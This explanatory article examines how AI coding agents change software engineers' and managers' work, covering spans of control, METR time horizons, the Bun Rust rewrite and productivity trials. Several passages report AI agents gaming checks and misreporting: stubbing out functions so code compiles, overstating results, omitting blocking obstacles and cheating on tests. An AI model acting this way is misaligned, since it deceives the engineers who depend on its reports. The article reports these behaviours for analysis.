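# How AI changes software engineering jobs, engineering management and the pay of both

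## What do software engineers and their managers do, and how are they organised?

Software engineering is the work of designing, writing, testing and maintaining computer programs. In the United States, about 1.7 million employees are software developers, and about 670,000 people manage computer staff and systems. Since the early 2020s, they have had help from large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text, including code, and can write code on request. Economists and employers disagree about how much these models will help and whose jobs and pay they will change. An engineer who writes code and a vice president three levels above do quite different work, so there is no reason to expect AI to affect both in the same way.

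### From request to release

Suppose a bank's customers often report a card lost and then find it the next day. They would like to freeze the card in the bank's app and unfreeze it when they find it.

A product manager usually picks this up first. Product managers decide what the software should do and in what order the team should build things, but they typically don't manage the engineers. Here, the product manager writes a specification covering who may freeze a card, what the customer sees, and what happens to a subscription payment that falls due while the card is frozen. Then an engineer, often a senior one, designs the software, deciding where to store the "frozen" mark, which of the bank's systems must check it before they approve a payment, and what to do if one of those systems is down.

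The team splits the design into pieces. A junior engineer might get the button and its screen, while someone with more experience takes the payment check. Each engineer writes code and automated tests, which are small programs that run the new code and compare the result with the right answer. Some firms also employ separate testers to look for faults the author did not think of. Before the code joins the rest of the bank's software, a second engineer reads it and asks for changes, a step called code review.

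Deployment means putting the new version on the machines that customers use. A careful team releases it to one customer in a hundred, watches for errors, and then widens the release. Maintenance follows and continues for as long as the feature exists. An engineer has to change the code again when, for example, the card network changes its rules or somebody discovers that frozen cards still pay motorway tolls.

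An engineering manager is responsible for the work, hiring, assessment and development of a team of engineers. At the bank, the manager wrote none of the code, but decided who was free to do the job, agreed a date with the product manager, and may have told the junior engineer afterwards what to do better next time. In a start-up with four employees, one person may do every step, including management.

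### Two ladders

An individual contributor is an engineer, at any level of seniority, who does technical work and has no direct reports. New graduates start as junior engineers with small, well-defined tasks and spend their early years building technical skill. Senior engineers who want to progress then choose between staying purely technical and managing technical teams, according to *Engineering Career Development*, part of the public staff handbook of GitLab, which makes programming tools. The next technical level is staff engineer, which GitLab treats as equal to engineering manager in base pay and prestige, so engineers can be promoted without becoming managers.

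The technical and management career ladders have equivalent levels for some way up. GitLab's *Engineering Leadership* pairs the principal engineer with the senior engineering manager and, at the top, the engineering fellow with the vice president of engineering. The distinguished engineer on the technical side and the director and senior director on the management side are between these levels. An engineering manager runs a team. Directors generally run several teams through their managers, and vice presidents manage several directors.

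Netlify (2021), a web-hosting company, separates its two career tracks by accountability, with individual contributors accountable for the product and managers for the people. Some of its engineers have tried management and returned to engineering.

Senior technical roles involve less coding than the name "individual contributor" might suggest. In GitLab's *Engineering Career Framework*, senior engineers take on large problems with vague requirements and coach their colleagues, and a staff engineer is the technical leader for part of the team's area. GitLab's *Engineering IC Leadership* advises these engineers to focus on helping others improve, because the company gains more from that than from work they do themselves. So engineers who manage nobody do a good deal of what an outsider would call management, such as teaching, unblocking colleagues and settling technical arguments.

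Company handbooks describe how a firm intends to work, which may differ from how it does work. These two firms also sell software products, and many engineers work for other kinds of business. In *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Board, found that about 40 percent of American workers in coding-intensive occupations are in computer systems design and related services, an industry that does much of its work under contract for other businesses. They note that the typical coder does not work at a Silicon Valley technology firm. Career ladders at contractors may well be shorter or less formal.

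### How many managers a firm needs

A manager's span of control is the number of people who report directly to that manager. A layer is one level of the reporting chain between the engineers and the chief executive. If every manager has the same span, dividing the number of engineers by the span gives the number of managers in the first layer, and dividing that result by the span gives the number in the next layer up, and so on.

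If every manager at a firm with 1,000 engineers has six direct reports, the firm needs 167 managers for the engineers (1,000 ÷ 6, rounded up), 28 to manage those 167, 5 to manage the 28, and 1 to manage the 5. That makes 201 managers in four layers. With twelve direct reports per manager, the same firm needs 84, then 7, then 1, for a total of 92 managers in three layers.

| | 1,000 engineers, span 6 | 1,000 engineers, span 12 | 500 engineers, span 6 |
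|---|---|---|---|
| Managers of engineers | 167 | 84 | 84 |
| Second layer | 28 | 7 | 14 |
| Third layer | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Fourth layer | 1 | none | 1 |
| All managers | 201 | 92 | 102 |

With a span of *s*, each layer of managers is 1/*s* the size of the layer below, so *N* engineers need about *N*/*s* + *N*/*s*² + … = *N*/(*s* − 1) managers. For 1,000 engineers, that gives 200 managers with a span of six and 91 with a span of twelve, close to the exact counts.

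Doubling the span removes 109 of the 201 posts, and 83 of those 109 belong to first-line managers, who each run a single team. Flattening, the removal of management layers (usually by widening spans), therefore affects first-line managers more than middle managers in this firm.

In the last column of the table, the firm keeps a span of six but employs half as many engineers. It then needs 102 managers, almost as steep a cut as the one from doubling the span. The managers' own work is unchanged in that case, but there are fewer engineers to manage. AI could therefore reduce the number of managers either by doing engineers' work or by letting each manager handle more engineers. We can't distinguish these from the number of managers alone, but the number of layers can help, since it falls from four to three when the span doubles and stays at four when the engineering staff halves.

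Real firms are less regular than this. The number of people reporting to each manager varies from team to team, and senior individual contributors count towards it too. At GitLab, principal engineers report to a senior manager, who can therefore take on fewer team managers.

### How US statistics sort these people

Much of the evidence on jobs comes from American official data, which divide the people in the bank example in an old-fashioned way. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, an entry in the US government's handbook of occupations, developers find out what users need and design the program, then work closely with the programmers who write the code. According to the bureau's *Computer Programmers* entry, programmers turn those designs into instructions a computer can follow, test them and fix the mistakes. Both entries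 describe some overlap, with some developers writing the code themselves and programmers in some businesses taking on design.

The third category, "computer and information systems managers", is broad. It can include an engineering manager at a software company, the head of a hospital's IT department or a chief technology officer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Information Systems Managers* lists among their duties deciding what staff a department needs, directing the work of developers and other computer staff, making the case for a project's funding and negotiating with suppliers.

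The latest headcounts are in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), which draws on a large survey of employers:

| Occupation | Employees, May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 92,230 |
| Software developers | 1,687,890 |
| Computer and information systems managers | 670,570 |

These counts exclude the self-employed. When it includes them, the Bureau estimates that there were 1,717,800 software developers in 2025. *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026) gives a far larger figure, 2.5 million in February 2026. The figures differ partly because the boundaries between job titles are unclear. The employer survey has about eighteen developers for every programmer, while the 2022 employment shares that Crane and Soto report from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of households, imply fewer than five. Three years of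 real change account for some of that difference, but the ratio probably also depends on whether a personnel office or a member of the household describes the job. Following one series over time is safer than comparing figures from different series.

The employer survey would also be slow to show a sudden change in the mix of occupations inside firms, because its May 2025 estimates combine answers collected between November 2022 and May 2025.

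Evidence on managers' spans of control has to come from companies' own records, because occupational statistics do not count team leads separately from developers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Classification principles* count people who mainly plan and direct resources as managers, but put supervisors of computer workers in the same category as the workers they supervise. The 1.69 million developers therefore include an unknown number of team leads. Dividing developers by managers gives 2.5, which is too low to be a plausible span, partly because these managers also direct support staff, security analysts and network administrators. Including all 4.83 million people in computer occupations raises the ratio to 7.2, but that still counts team leads as workers rather than managers.

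### Tasks, jobs and exposure

A task is a single piece of work, such as fixing a fault in the payment check. A job is the set of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. The distinction matters because AI takes over or speeds up tasks, while employment statistics count jobs.

O*NET OnLine, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor, lists seventeen tasks for software developers. By a generous count, three involve writing or changing code. The rest include consulting customers, writing project status reports, setting performance standards, coordinating installation and training users. Two nearly identical entries cover supervising programmers and other technical staff. Programming skill also has some importance in management jobs. In Crane and Soto's tabulation of O*NET's ratings, which run from 1 to 5, the importance of programming skill is 4.75 for computer programmers and 2.75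 for computer and information systems managers.

Tasks can also move from one job to another, so the decline of a job title is weak evidence that the work has disappeared. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects companies to automate repetitive programming tasks and to pass some of the more skilled ones from programmers to developers. Bessen notes that the job title "computer programmer" has been declining for decades, while the number of people writing software has grown.

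Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. If AI could help with only the three coding tasks among the 17 on O*NET's list, a developer's exposure would be 18 percent. That would understate how much AI could help someone who spends most of the week on those three. Crane and Soto ran into this problem when they estimated the importance of programming from the official task descriptions. Developers came out fairly low, but people's own accounts of their duties suggested that programming was more important, and the two economists overrode the estimate.

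Researchers usually measure exposure by asking people, or a language model, to judge each task. Crane and Soto compare scores of that kind with records of what people use Claude, the AI company Anthropic's chatbot, for. In the first release of those records, from February 2025, computer and mathematical occupations made up 3.4 percent of the workforce, but their tasks accounted for more than a third of the queries, nearly all of them about programming. The records left out business customers, and use differs from exposure because people may ignore a tool that would help them. The two measures disagree about many occupations, but both put coders among the most exposed.

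A firm can use AI in highly exposed work either for automation, where AI does a task in place of a person, or for augmentation, where AI helps a person do it. If an engineer at the bank types out the payment check while an AI tool suggests the next few lines, the tool is augmenting her work. If she has an AI system write the code, run the tests and return a finished change for her to review, the bank has automated the coding. She still has a job, and may get through more in a day than before.

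Augmentation does not guarantee that everyone keeps their job, either. Crane and Soto class coding assistants as complements to coders because the tools let a coder finish tasks faster, but they point out that this can mean fewer coders if customers want little more software than before. If demand grows enough, employment could rise instead. Managers are in a similar position. Suppose an AI tool only drafts status reports and schedules, and the time saved lets each manager lead up to twelve people instead of six. The firm with 1,000 engineers could then do without 109 of its managers, even though the tool cannot do any manager's whole job.

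## Which programming tasks does AI do well, and which does it still fail at?

As of the end of 2026, AI does best at programming tasks that come with an automatic test of the result, such as translating an existing program into another language. It struggles more with code that must fit into a company's private systems, and most with inventing methods or judging which idea is worth pursuing. When engineers give AI a programming task, they usually use an agent, a language model that can open files, run commands, read the output and try again without a person approving each step.

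Four properties of a task might explain this order: whether a computer can check the result, how fully the person assigning the task can specify it, whether it takes minutes or weeks, and whether it depends on things that only people inside the company know, such as why the bank's payment system must never restart on the last Friday of the month.

The effect on jobs depends on which explanation is right. AI can handle longer tasks every few months, so if length were the main obstacle, it would soon be able to do most programming work. Experienced staff would be protected for longer if the main obstacle were knowledge that nobody has written down. The explanations are hard to separate because short tasks are usually also easy to specify and check, so the informative cases are tasks that have some of these properties but not others.

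### How long a task can AI finish?

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures length with a time horizon: the length of task, in a skilled person's time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the method. METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a large set. An agent then attempts the tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. In a simple form, the chance that the agent completes a task of *t* hours is

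*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If *b* is 1, the agent succeeds four times in five on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon, and once in five on tasks four times as long. The hours are always the human's, and the agent itself may finish much sooner.

The best public model had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, and estimates that horizons double about every 3.6 months. Going from one hour to 27 in twenty months is slightly slower, at about 4.2 months per doubling. A small mismatch is unsurprising because the two endpoints come from different sets of tasks and METR fits its trend to many models.

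METR (2026) acknowledged in January that its previous set of tasks had relatively few that the latest models could not do, which makes it hard to tell a strong model from a very strong one, so it had to change the tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6. The estimated length of task it could complete, measured by how long a person would take, was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The new set contains much longer tasks, but *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human completion times are estimates. Paying enough experts to spend a week on each task would be expensive.

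To test how much the guesses about human task times matter, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's calculation with more uncertainty about those times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. METR's evidence is therefore more reliable on how fast horizons are growing than on how long they are today.

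A more basic limit is that the 27-hour figure applies only to tasks with checkable answers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the many people who post the graph as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. That conclusion also needs evidence from ordinary work.

### What happens with real tasks

OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46 percent of the research tasks that its own researchers gave them and that would take a person two to four hours. In March the figure was 23 percent.

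These are records of everyday work rather than an experiment, and researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. The success rate understates progress if they assign harder tasks as the agents improve, and it overstates how much of the whole job AI could do if they keep back tasks they expect an agent to get wrong. The rate also depends on what counts as success. According to the newsletter The Rundown AI, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's earlier report, from September, had needed human intervention, and the success charts left out uncertain outcomes.

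Even so, the gap between these figures and METR's is large. If success falls with task length roughly as it does on METR's curve, 46 percent at about three hours implies a horizon of two to three hours, around a tenth of METR's 27 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison for an 80 percent success rate. It gives an adjusted figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and a figure of nine minutes for Google's. The corresponding estimates from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, though the exact multiples are uncertain because those estimates are extrapolated. Faisal reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones.

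Success also varies a lot by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs. They failed at 75 percent of tasks involving complex inference code, the code that runs a finished model to answer users' requests.

This gap may exist because inference code has to work with the company's particular chips, other software and traffic, so a change that is correct in isolation can still break something. An agent that monitors a training run mostly reads measurements and changes very little. Differences in how easily the work can be checked are a less plausible explanation. Engineers can test inference code automatically by comparing its answers with those of the old code and timing both, while monitoring is, if anything, harder to score because the agent has to notice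 a problem that nobody described in advance. This explanation is tentative, since two percentages are not enough to separate the effects of missing company knowledge from those of technical difficulty.

This work is expensive. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, and the heaviest use reached $23,000 a day. OpenAI owns the models, so its real costs are presumably lower.

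### Two rewrites with a test already in place

Some of the most impressive projects AI completed in 2026 were rewrites of very large programs. Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, consisted of 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it to Rust because Rust's compiler, the program that turns code into something a machine can run, rejects many of the memory mistakes that had been making Bun crash. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude did the work in 11 days in May with one engineer supervising. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

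Bun already had about 60,000 tests, containing more than a million individual comparisons. The tests were written in TypeScript, so they worked regardless of the language Bun was written in. Before anyone started, success was therefore precisely defined as passing the tests that the old program passed.

Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a written guide. He tried the procedure on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file, two others saw only the change and looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. The first complete draft did not run. At one point the compiler listed about 16,000 errors, which the copies worked through before moving on to the failing tests. Two days after the first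 full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong, rather than fixing the code by hand. Early on, the agents were overwriting each other's work, so he changed their instructions to forbid the commands responsible. Later, when their goal was to get the code to compile, they replaced troublesome functions with empty ones that compiled but did nothing. He added a rule for the reviewing agents, and this stopped within a few hours. He also read a lot of the new code side by side with the old. His work combined parts of a senior engineer's job and a manager's.

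The Bun team puts the AI bill at around $165,000 at list prices. That is $55,000 for each of the three engineer-years in Sumner's estimate, not counting his own time. Using AI didn't save the company three engineers' pay, though, because the team would never have done the job by hand. Realistically, it would have left Bun in Zig and kept fixing its bugs one by one.

The team has found and fixed 19 faults that the rewrite introduced and the tests missed. In one, an agent left a placeholder number in the code, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that real projects exceeded.

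The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes how a rewrite estimated at nine months typically takes 18 months or more, because colleagues keep adding features to the old program that the new one then has to match. An 11-day rewrite leaves them much less time to add features.

*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub took about three and a half months to rebuild the software that runs its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust. One engineer, backed by a team, led most of the work. He or she estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. As at Bun, the engineers could compare the new program with a working one. The project took nearly ten times as long as Bun's and used less AI, so people's time was probably a larger share of the cost.

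Anthropic owns Bun and GitHub sells Copilot, so both companies have a commercial interest in reporting good results. The engineers who led the projects also supplied the estimates of how long the work would have taken people. But even if those estimates are double the true figures, the time saved is very large.

### Problems without a map

Bun's agents did not have to decide what Bun should do. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave models a more open problem: invent an AI training method as good as one that people had recently found and the models had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, despite thousands of dollars of experiments. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew of the method, so their results are little evidence that they could invent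 one.

Here a computer could score every attempt, and the models still failed. This may differ from Bun because an agent can learn less from a bad score. A failing test in Bun narrows the fault to one feature and often to a few lines, while a poor training result rules out only one idea, at some expense, and leaves the agent to think of another. The comparison rests on one method and two models that are no longer the newest, so it doesn't establish a permanent limit.

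METR found a similar weakness on a task that computers couldn't score. It asked models to design tests of AI that its own researchers might use, and the researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models are improving at this too. METR rated every model "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", as quoted by Faisal. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so nobody can yet reliably estimate a doubling time for judgement. Managers also help decide what is worth building, which raises further questions about what AI can judge.

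Agents can also misreport their own failures. In Epoch AI's test, the models overstated their results in their write-ups. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

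Suppose a bank asks an AI agent to stop frozen cards from paying motorway tolls, but the agent can't open the file that lists the toll operators. If it returns a change that looks complete and doesn't mention the file, the bank's tests may still pass because none of them covers tolls. An engineer then has to read the code to find the gap, which is one reason AI speeds up a team's overall work less than its coding.

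### Which explanation fits?

A task's length alone explains little about whether AI can do it. Agents finished Bun, which was about three years of human work, yet by Naam's figures AI fails one in five 16-minute tasks at OpenAI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Difficulty did rise steadily with length outside that range, so length matters among tasks of a similar kind. But the agents could split Bun into 1,448 files and thousands of failing tests, so each piece of the work was fairly short.

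A full specification helps, and the old program gave the rewrites an unusually good one. But a full specification is neither necessary nor sufficient for success. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, on its own from a "fairly underspecified prompt". Epoch AI's models had a clear goal but missed it by a long way.

Automatic checking fits more of the cases, partly because it helps AI both during and after training. Developers train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and training makes successful approaches more likely. Newsroom America explains that this method has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in those two fields.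 After training, an agent can use the same kind of check to find its own mistakes and try again, as Bun's agents did thousands of times.

AI models score high on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 solved 80.3 percent of the software engineering tasks in SWE-Bench Pro (Leodex, *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*). GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*).

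AI can pass a test without doing good work, though. Buntz notes that OpenAI's own documentation for GPT-5.6 Sol says the model sometimes cheats. When METR (2026) tried to measure the same model's time horizon, the result depended heavily on how its staff detected and treated some of the model's behaviour. Solutions that pass without cheating can also fall short. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers, the people who look after a shared program, rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, an older benchmark. Their reasons were poor code quality and breaches of the project's conventions. That finding dates from April or earlier, and newer models may do better.

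The maintainers' objections are also the best direct evidence that unwritten knowledge matters. Every project has habits that its tests don't cover, and newcomers usually learn them from colleagues during code review. AI's lack of this knowledge would also explain the poor results on OpenAI's inference code and some of the gap between METR's tasks and real ones. It can't explain the results of Epoch AI's test, which had nothing to do with how a particular company works. No one in these studies measured how much unwritten knowledge a task requires, so it is easy to blame any failure on a lack of it.

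Unwritten knowledge can be written down, as when Sumner's three hours of conversation became a guide that every agent could follow. A firm that records its conventions and the reasons for its designs should be able to hand more work to AI than one that relies on a few people's memories, and those people may be easier to replace once their knowledge is recorded.

The best explanation is that AI can finish a task when quick, frequent checks cover most of what the customer wants. Otherwise a person has to supply what the checks leave out, such as a house rule, a new idea or an opinion about what is useful. In the bank example, the button and screen that went to the junior engineer are the easiest part to hand to AI. The payment check is riskier because it has to work with several of the bank's other systems. No test can cover what happens to a subscription while a card is frozen until somebody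 decides what should happen.

The table lists tasks from most to least automated. The results use different measures, so the order is partly a judgement and neighbouring rows could be swapped.

| Task | How far AI gets | Likely main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a large program that has thorough tests | All of Bun in 11 days, with one engineer supervising | Behaviour that the tests miss |
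| Well-described tasks with automatic tests | 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro and 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, June 2026 | Code quality and project conventions |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% success at OpenAI | Unclear |
| Checkable tasks that take a skilled person about 27 hours | 50% success for the best public models | Length |
| Real research tasks of two to four hours | 46% success at OpenAI | Varies by task |
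| Complex inference code | 25% success at OpenAI | Fit with the company's other systems |
| Inventing a new training method | 15% and 2% of the human method's gain | Finding the next idea to try |
| Designing a test that METR's researchers would use | No usable designs | Judging what is useful |

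## How much faster does a whole team get when coding gets faster?

If coding takes less than half of a team's time, making it ten times faster will not double what the team delivers unless the rest of the work speeds up too. At the bank, AI might write the code for the card-freezing button in minutes, but the product manager still has to settle the rules, a second engineer has to review the change, and the team has to release it carefully.

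### The arithmetic

Let *s* be the share of a team's time that goes on coding, and suppose AI makes coding *k* times faster. Work that used to take one hour now takes (1 − *s*) hours for everything except coding, plus *s*/*k* hours for coding. The team's output per hour therefore rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program runs when extra processors speed up only part of it, also applies here. If coding takes 44 percent of the time and becomes ten times faster, output rises by a factor of 1/(0.56 + 0.044), or about 1.66. Even if coding took no time, the factor would be only 1/0.56, or about 1.79.

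The 44 percent comes from *Generative AI and Distributed Work* by Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024), a study of open-source developers. It is coding's share of their actions on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, not of their working hours. GitHub doesn't record most meetings, so the figure for salaried engineers may well be lower. Dubach (2026), in a blog post on AI and productivity, puts coding at 25 to 35 percent of the software development cycle.

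| Coding's share of the time | Coding twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| 35% | 1.21 | 1.46 | 1.54 |
| 44% | 1.28 | 1.66 | 1.79 |

These factors assume that people can move freely from coding to whatever else needs doing. Suppose the bank's engineers write ten changes a week, and two senior colleagues together have time to review twelve. If AI doubles the engineers' output to twenty changes, the team can still release only twelve, a gain of 20 percent, and eight unreviewed changes join the queue every week. To get the rest of the gain, some of the engineers have to switch from writing code to reviewing it.

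The formula also assumes that the other work takes as long as before. If coding is ten times faster but each feature needs 71 percent more time for other work, such as review and repairs, the team's speedup falls from 1.66 to 1, which is no gain at all. If AI instead halves the other work, the speedup rises to 3.1. So once coding is fast, changes in the other 56 percent matter far more than further improvements in coding.

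### What happened to the other work

When GitHub put Copilot on general sale in June 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues had an unusually good opportunity to study this. Copilot was then a code-completion tool, which suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. GitHub gave it free to maintainers of leading open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. To qualify, a maintainer's project had to rank high enough on a secret GitHub list. Because developers could not see the ranking or influence their position to cross the threshold, those just above and just below it should have been much alike except for the free access.

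The data cover 187,489 developers week by week from July 2022 to July 2024. Among those near the threshold, eligibility raised coding's share of activity by 5.4 percentage points, or 12.4 percent of its starting level, and lowered project management's share by 10 points, or 24.9 percent. "Project management" here means discussing reported problems, planning, and reviewing other people's work, so it overlaps only partly with an engineering manager's job.

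The research team gives two mechanisms. First, developers worked more on their own. Those with free access to Copilot added more code directly to projects, asked fewer colleagues for reviews and closed reported problems at a higher rate. Copilot apparently answered questions they would otherwise have asked another person. Second, developers explored more. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (2025), eligible developers worked on 15 more new projects than ineligible ones, and their exposure to new programming languages rose by nearly 22 percent.

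The first mechanism would make the formula underestimate the speedup, since some of the other work disappears along with the coding time. Exploration has the opposite effect, at least for an employer who wants one particular product sooner, because developers spend some of the saved time on other things.

Such a large effect is hard to explain given how few people used the tool. Eligibility raised the share of people who ever tried Copilot by about 6 percentage points, to roughly 16 percent. If only those users changed their habits, each would have had to cut project management by around 60 points to lower the average by 10, but project management made up only about 40 percent of their activity to begin with. Colleagues on the same projects may have affected one another, or the groups on either side of the threshold may have differed in some other way. The estimated one-quarter drop in project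 management is therefore a doubtful forecast for a company, where engineers also have less freedom to choose their tasks.

### What the trials measured

Experiments that randomly assign access to AI, by person or by task, avoid this problem, but most have measured individual engineers rather than whole teams.

In an early experiment, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked 95 professional programmers to write the same small web server. Those with Copilot took 56 percent less time than those without it. The task was short, self-contained and easy to check, the kind of task AI does best.

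*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2024) combined experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. It found that access to a code-completion tool raised the number of completed tasks by 26 percent, though the estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

Between February and June 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers work through 246 tasks from their own projects, whose code they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, but the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 percent faster. This is a good reason to distrust surveys in which engineers estimate their own gains.

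A larger trial began in August 2025, when many developers were using coding agents. METR (2026) reported in February that ten developers from the first trial now took 18 percent less time with AI and 47 new recruits took 4 percent less, though both confidence intervals include zero.

| Trial | Participants | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 programmers, one set task | 56% less time |
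| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 developers at three companies | 26% more tasks completed |
| METR, early 2025 | 16 experienced developers, 246 tasks | 19% more time (interval: 2% to 39% more) |
| METR, from August 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) |
| METR, from August 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) |

The tasks in the table changed from a standard exercise to mature projects whose maintainers had years of experience, so the table doesn't show that AI helped less as it improved. The ten people who took part in both METR trials were slower with AI in the first and apparently faster with it in the second.

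METR considers its later results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those who did held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Some participants found it hard to say how long a task had taken because they did something else while the agent worked.

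Most of these problems make the measured speedup too small, and METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger. A reanalysis by the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, partly supports this. The speedup was 6 percent overall but 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Twelve percent is modest, though the speedup might have been much larger on the tasks that developers held back. The trial began more than a year ago, so it is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

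### Code review as the new bottleneck

None of these trials followed a change through to the customer. *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025) came closer, using the work records of more than 10,000 developers on 1,255 teams. It was published by Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. Developers on teams that used AI heavily completed 21 percent more tasks and merged 98 percent more changes into the shared code. But each change spent 91 percent longer in review, and the average change was about two and a half times as large. Across whole companies, Faros found no significant link between AI use and performance.

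Those teams merged about 1.6 times as many changes for every task they finished. Some of the extra changes may be useful work that the task count missed, while others may be wordier code or repairs to earlier changes. AI will therefore look much more productive to a firm that counts merged changes than to one that counts finished tasks. Faros did not assign AI at random, so the heavy users may have differed in other ways, and its figures predate the current agents.

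More recent evidence on review is mostly opinion. *The Future of Software Engineering* (2026), from the consultancy Thoughtworks, summarises a June retreat for senior technologists. Participants repeatedly concluded that checking code, rather than producing it, had become the bottleneck, because agents write code much faster than a team can come to trust it. Thoughtworks sells help with such problems, but the complaint fits the Faros data and the evidence that agents sometimes leave out what went wrong.

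Firms can speed up review without hiring more reviewers. The Thoughtworks summary questions whether having a person read every change guarantees quality, and recommends cheaper automatic checks. One is mutation testing, in which a program adds errors to the code to see whether the tests catch them. The bank might let automatic checks approve a new button colour and have senior engineers review changes to payments. Bun relied on agents for much more of its reviewing, but its tests were unusually thorough.

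### Two AI companies, two answers

AI developers should be among the first to show faster delivery, since they have the newest models and engineers who know how to use them. At Google, AI wrote 25 percent of new code in October 2024, 50 percent by the autumn of 2025, and later 75 percent, with human developers reviewing it, according to The Decoder, as quoted by Human Progress. Yet in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), Google reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research and development. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026).

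These figures are compatible. If an engineer spends an hour telling an agent what to write and another hour reading the result, AI has written all of the code but may have saved very little time. AI research also depends on computing power for experiments, which faster coding does not provide. Google attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to extra computing power and organisational investment.

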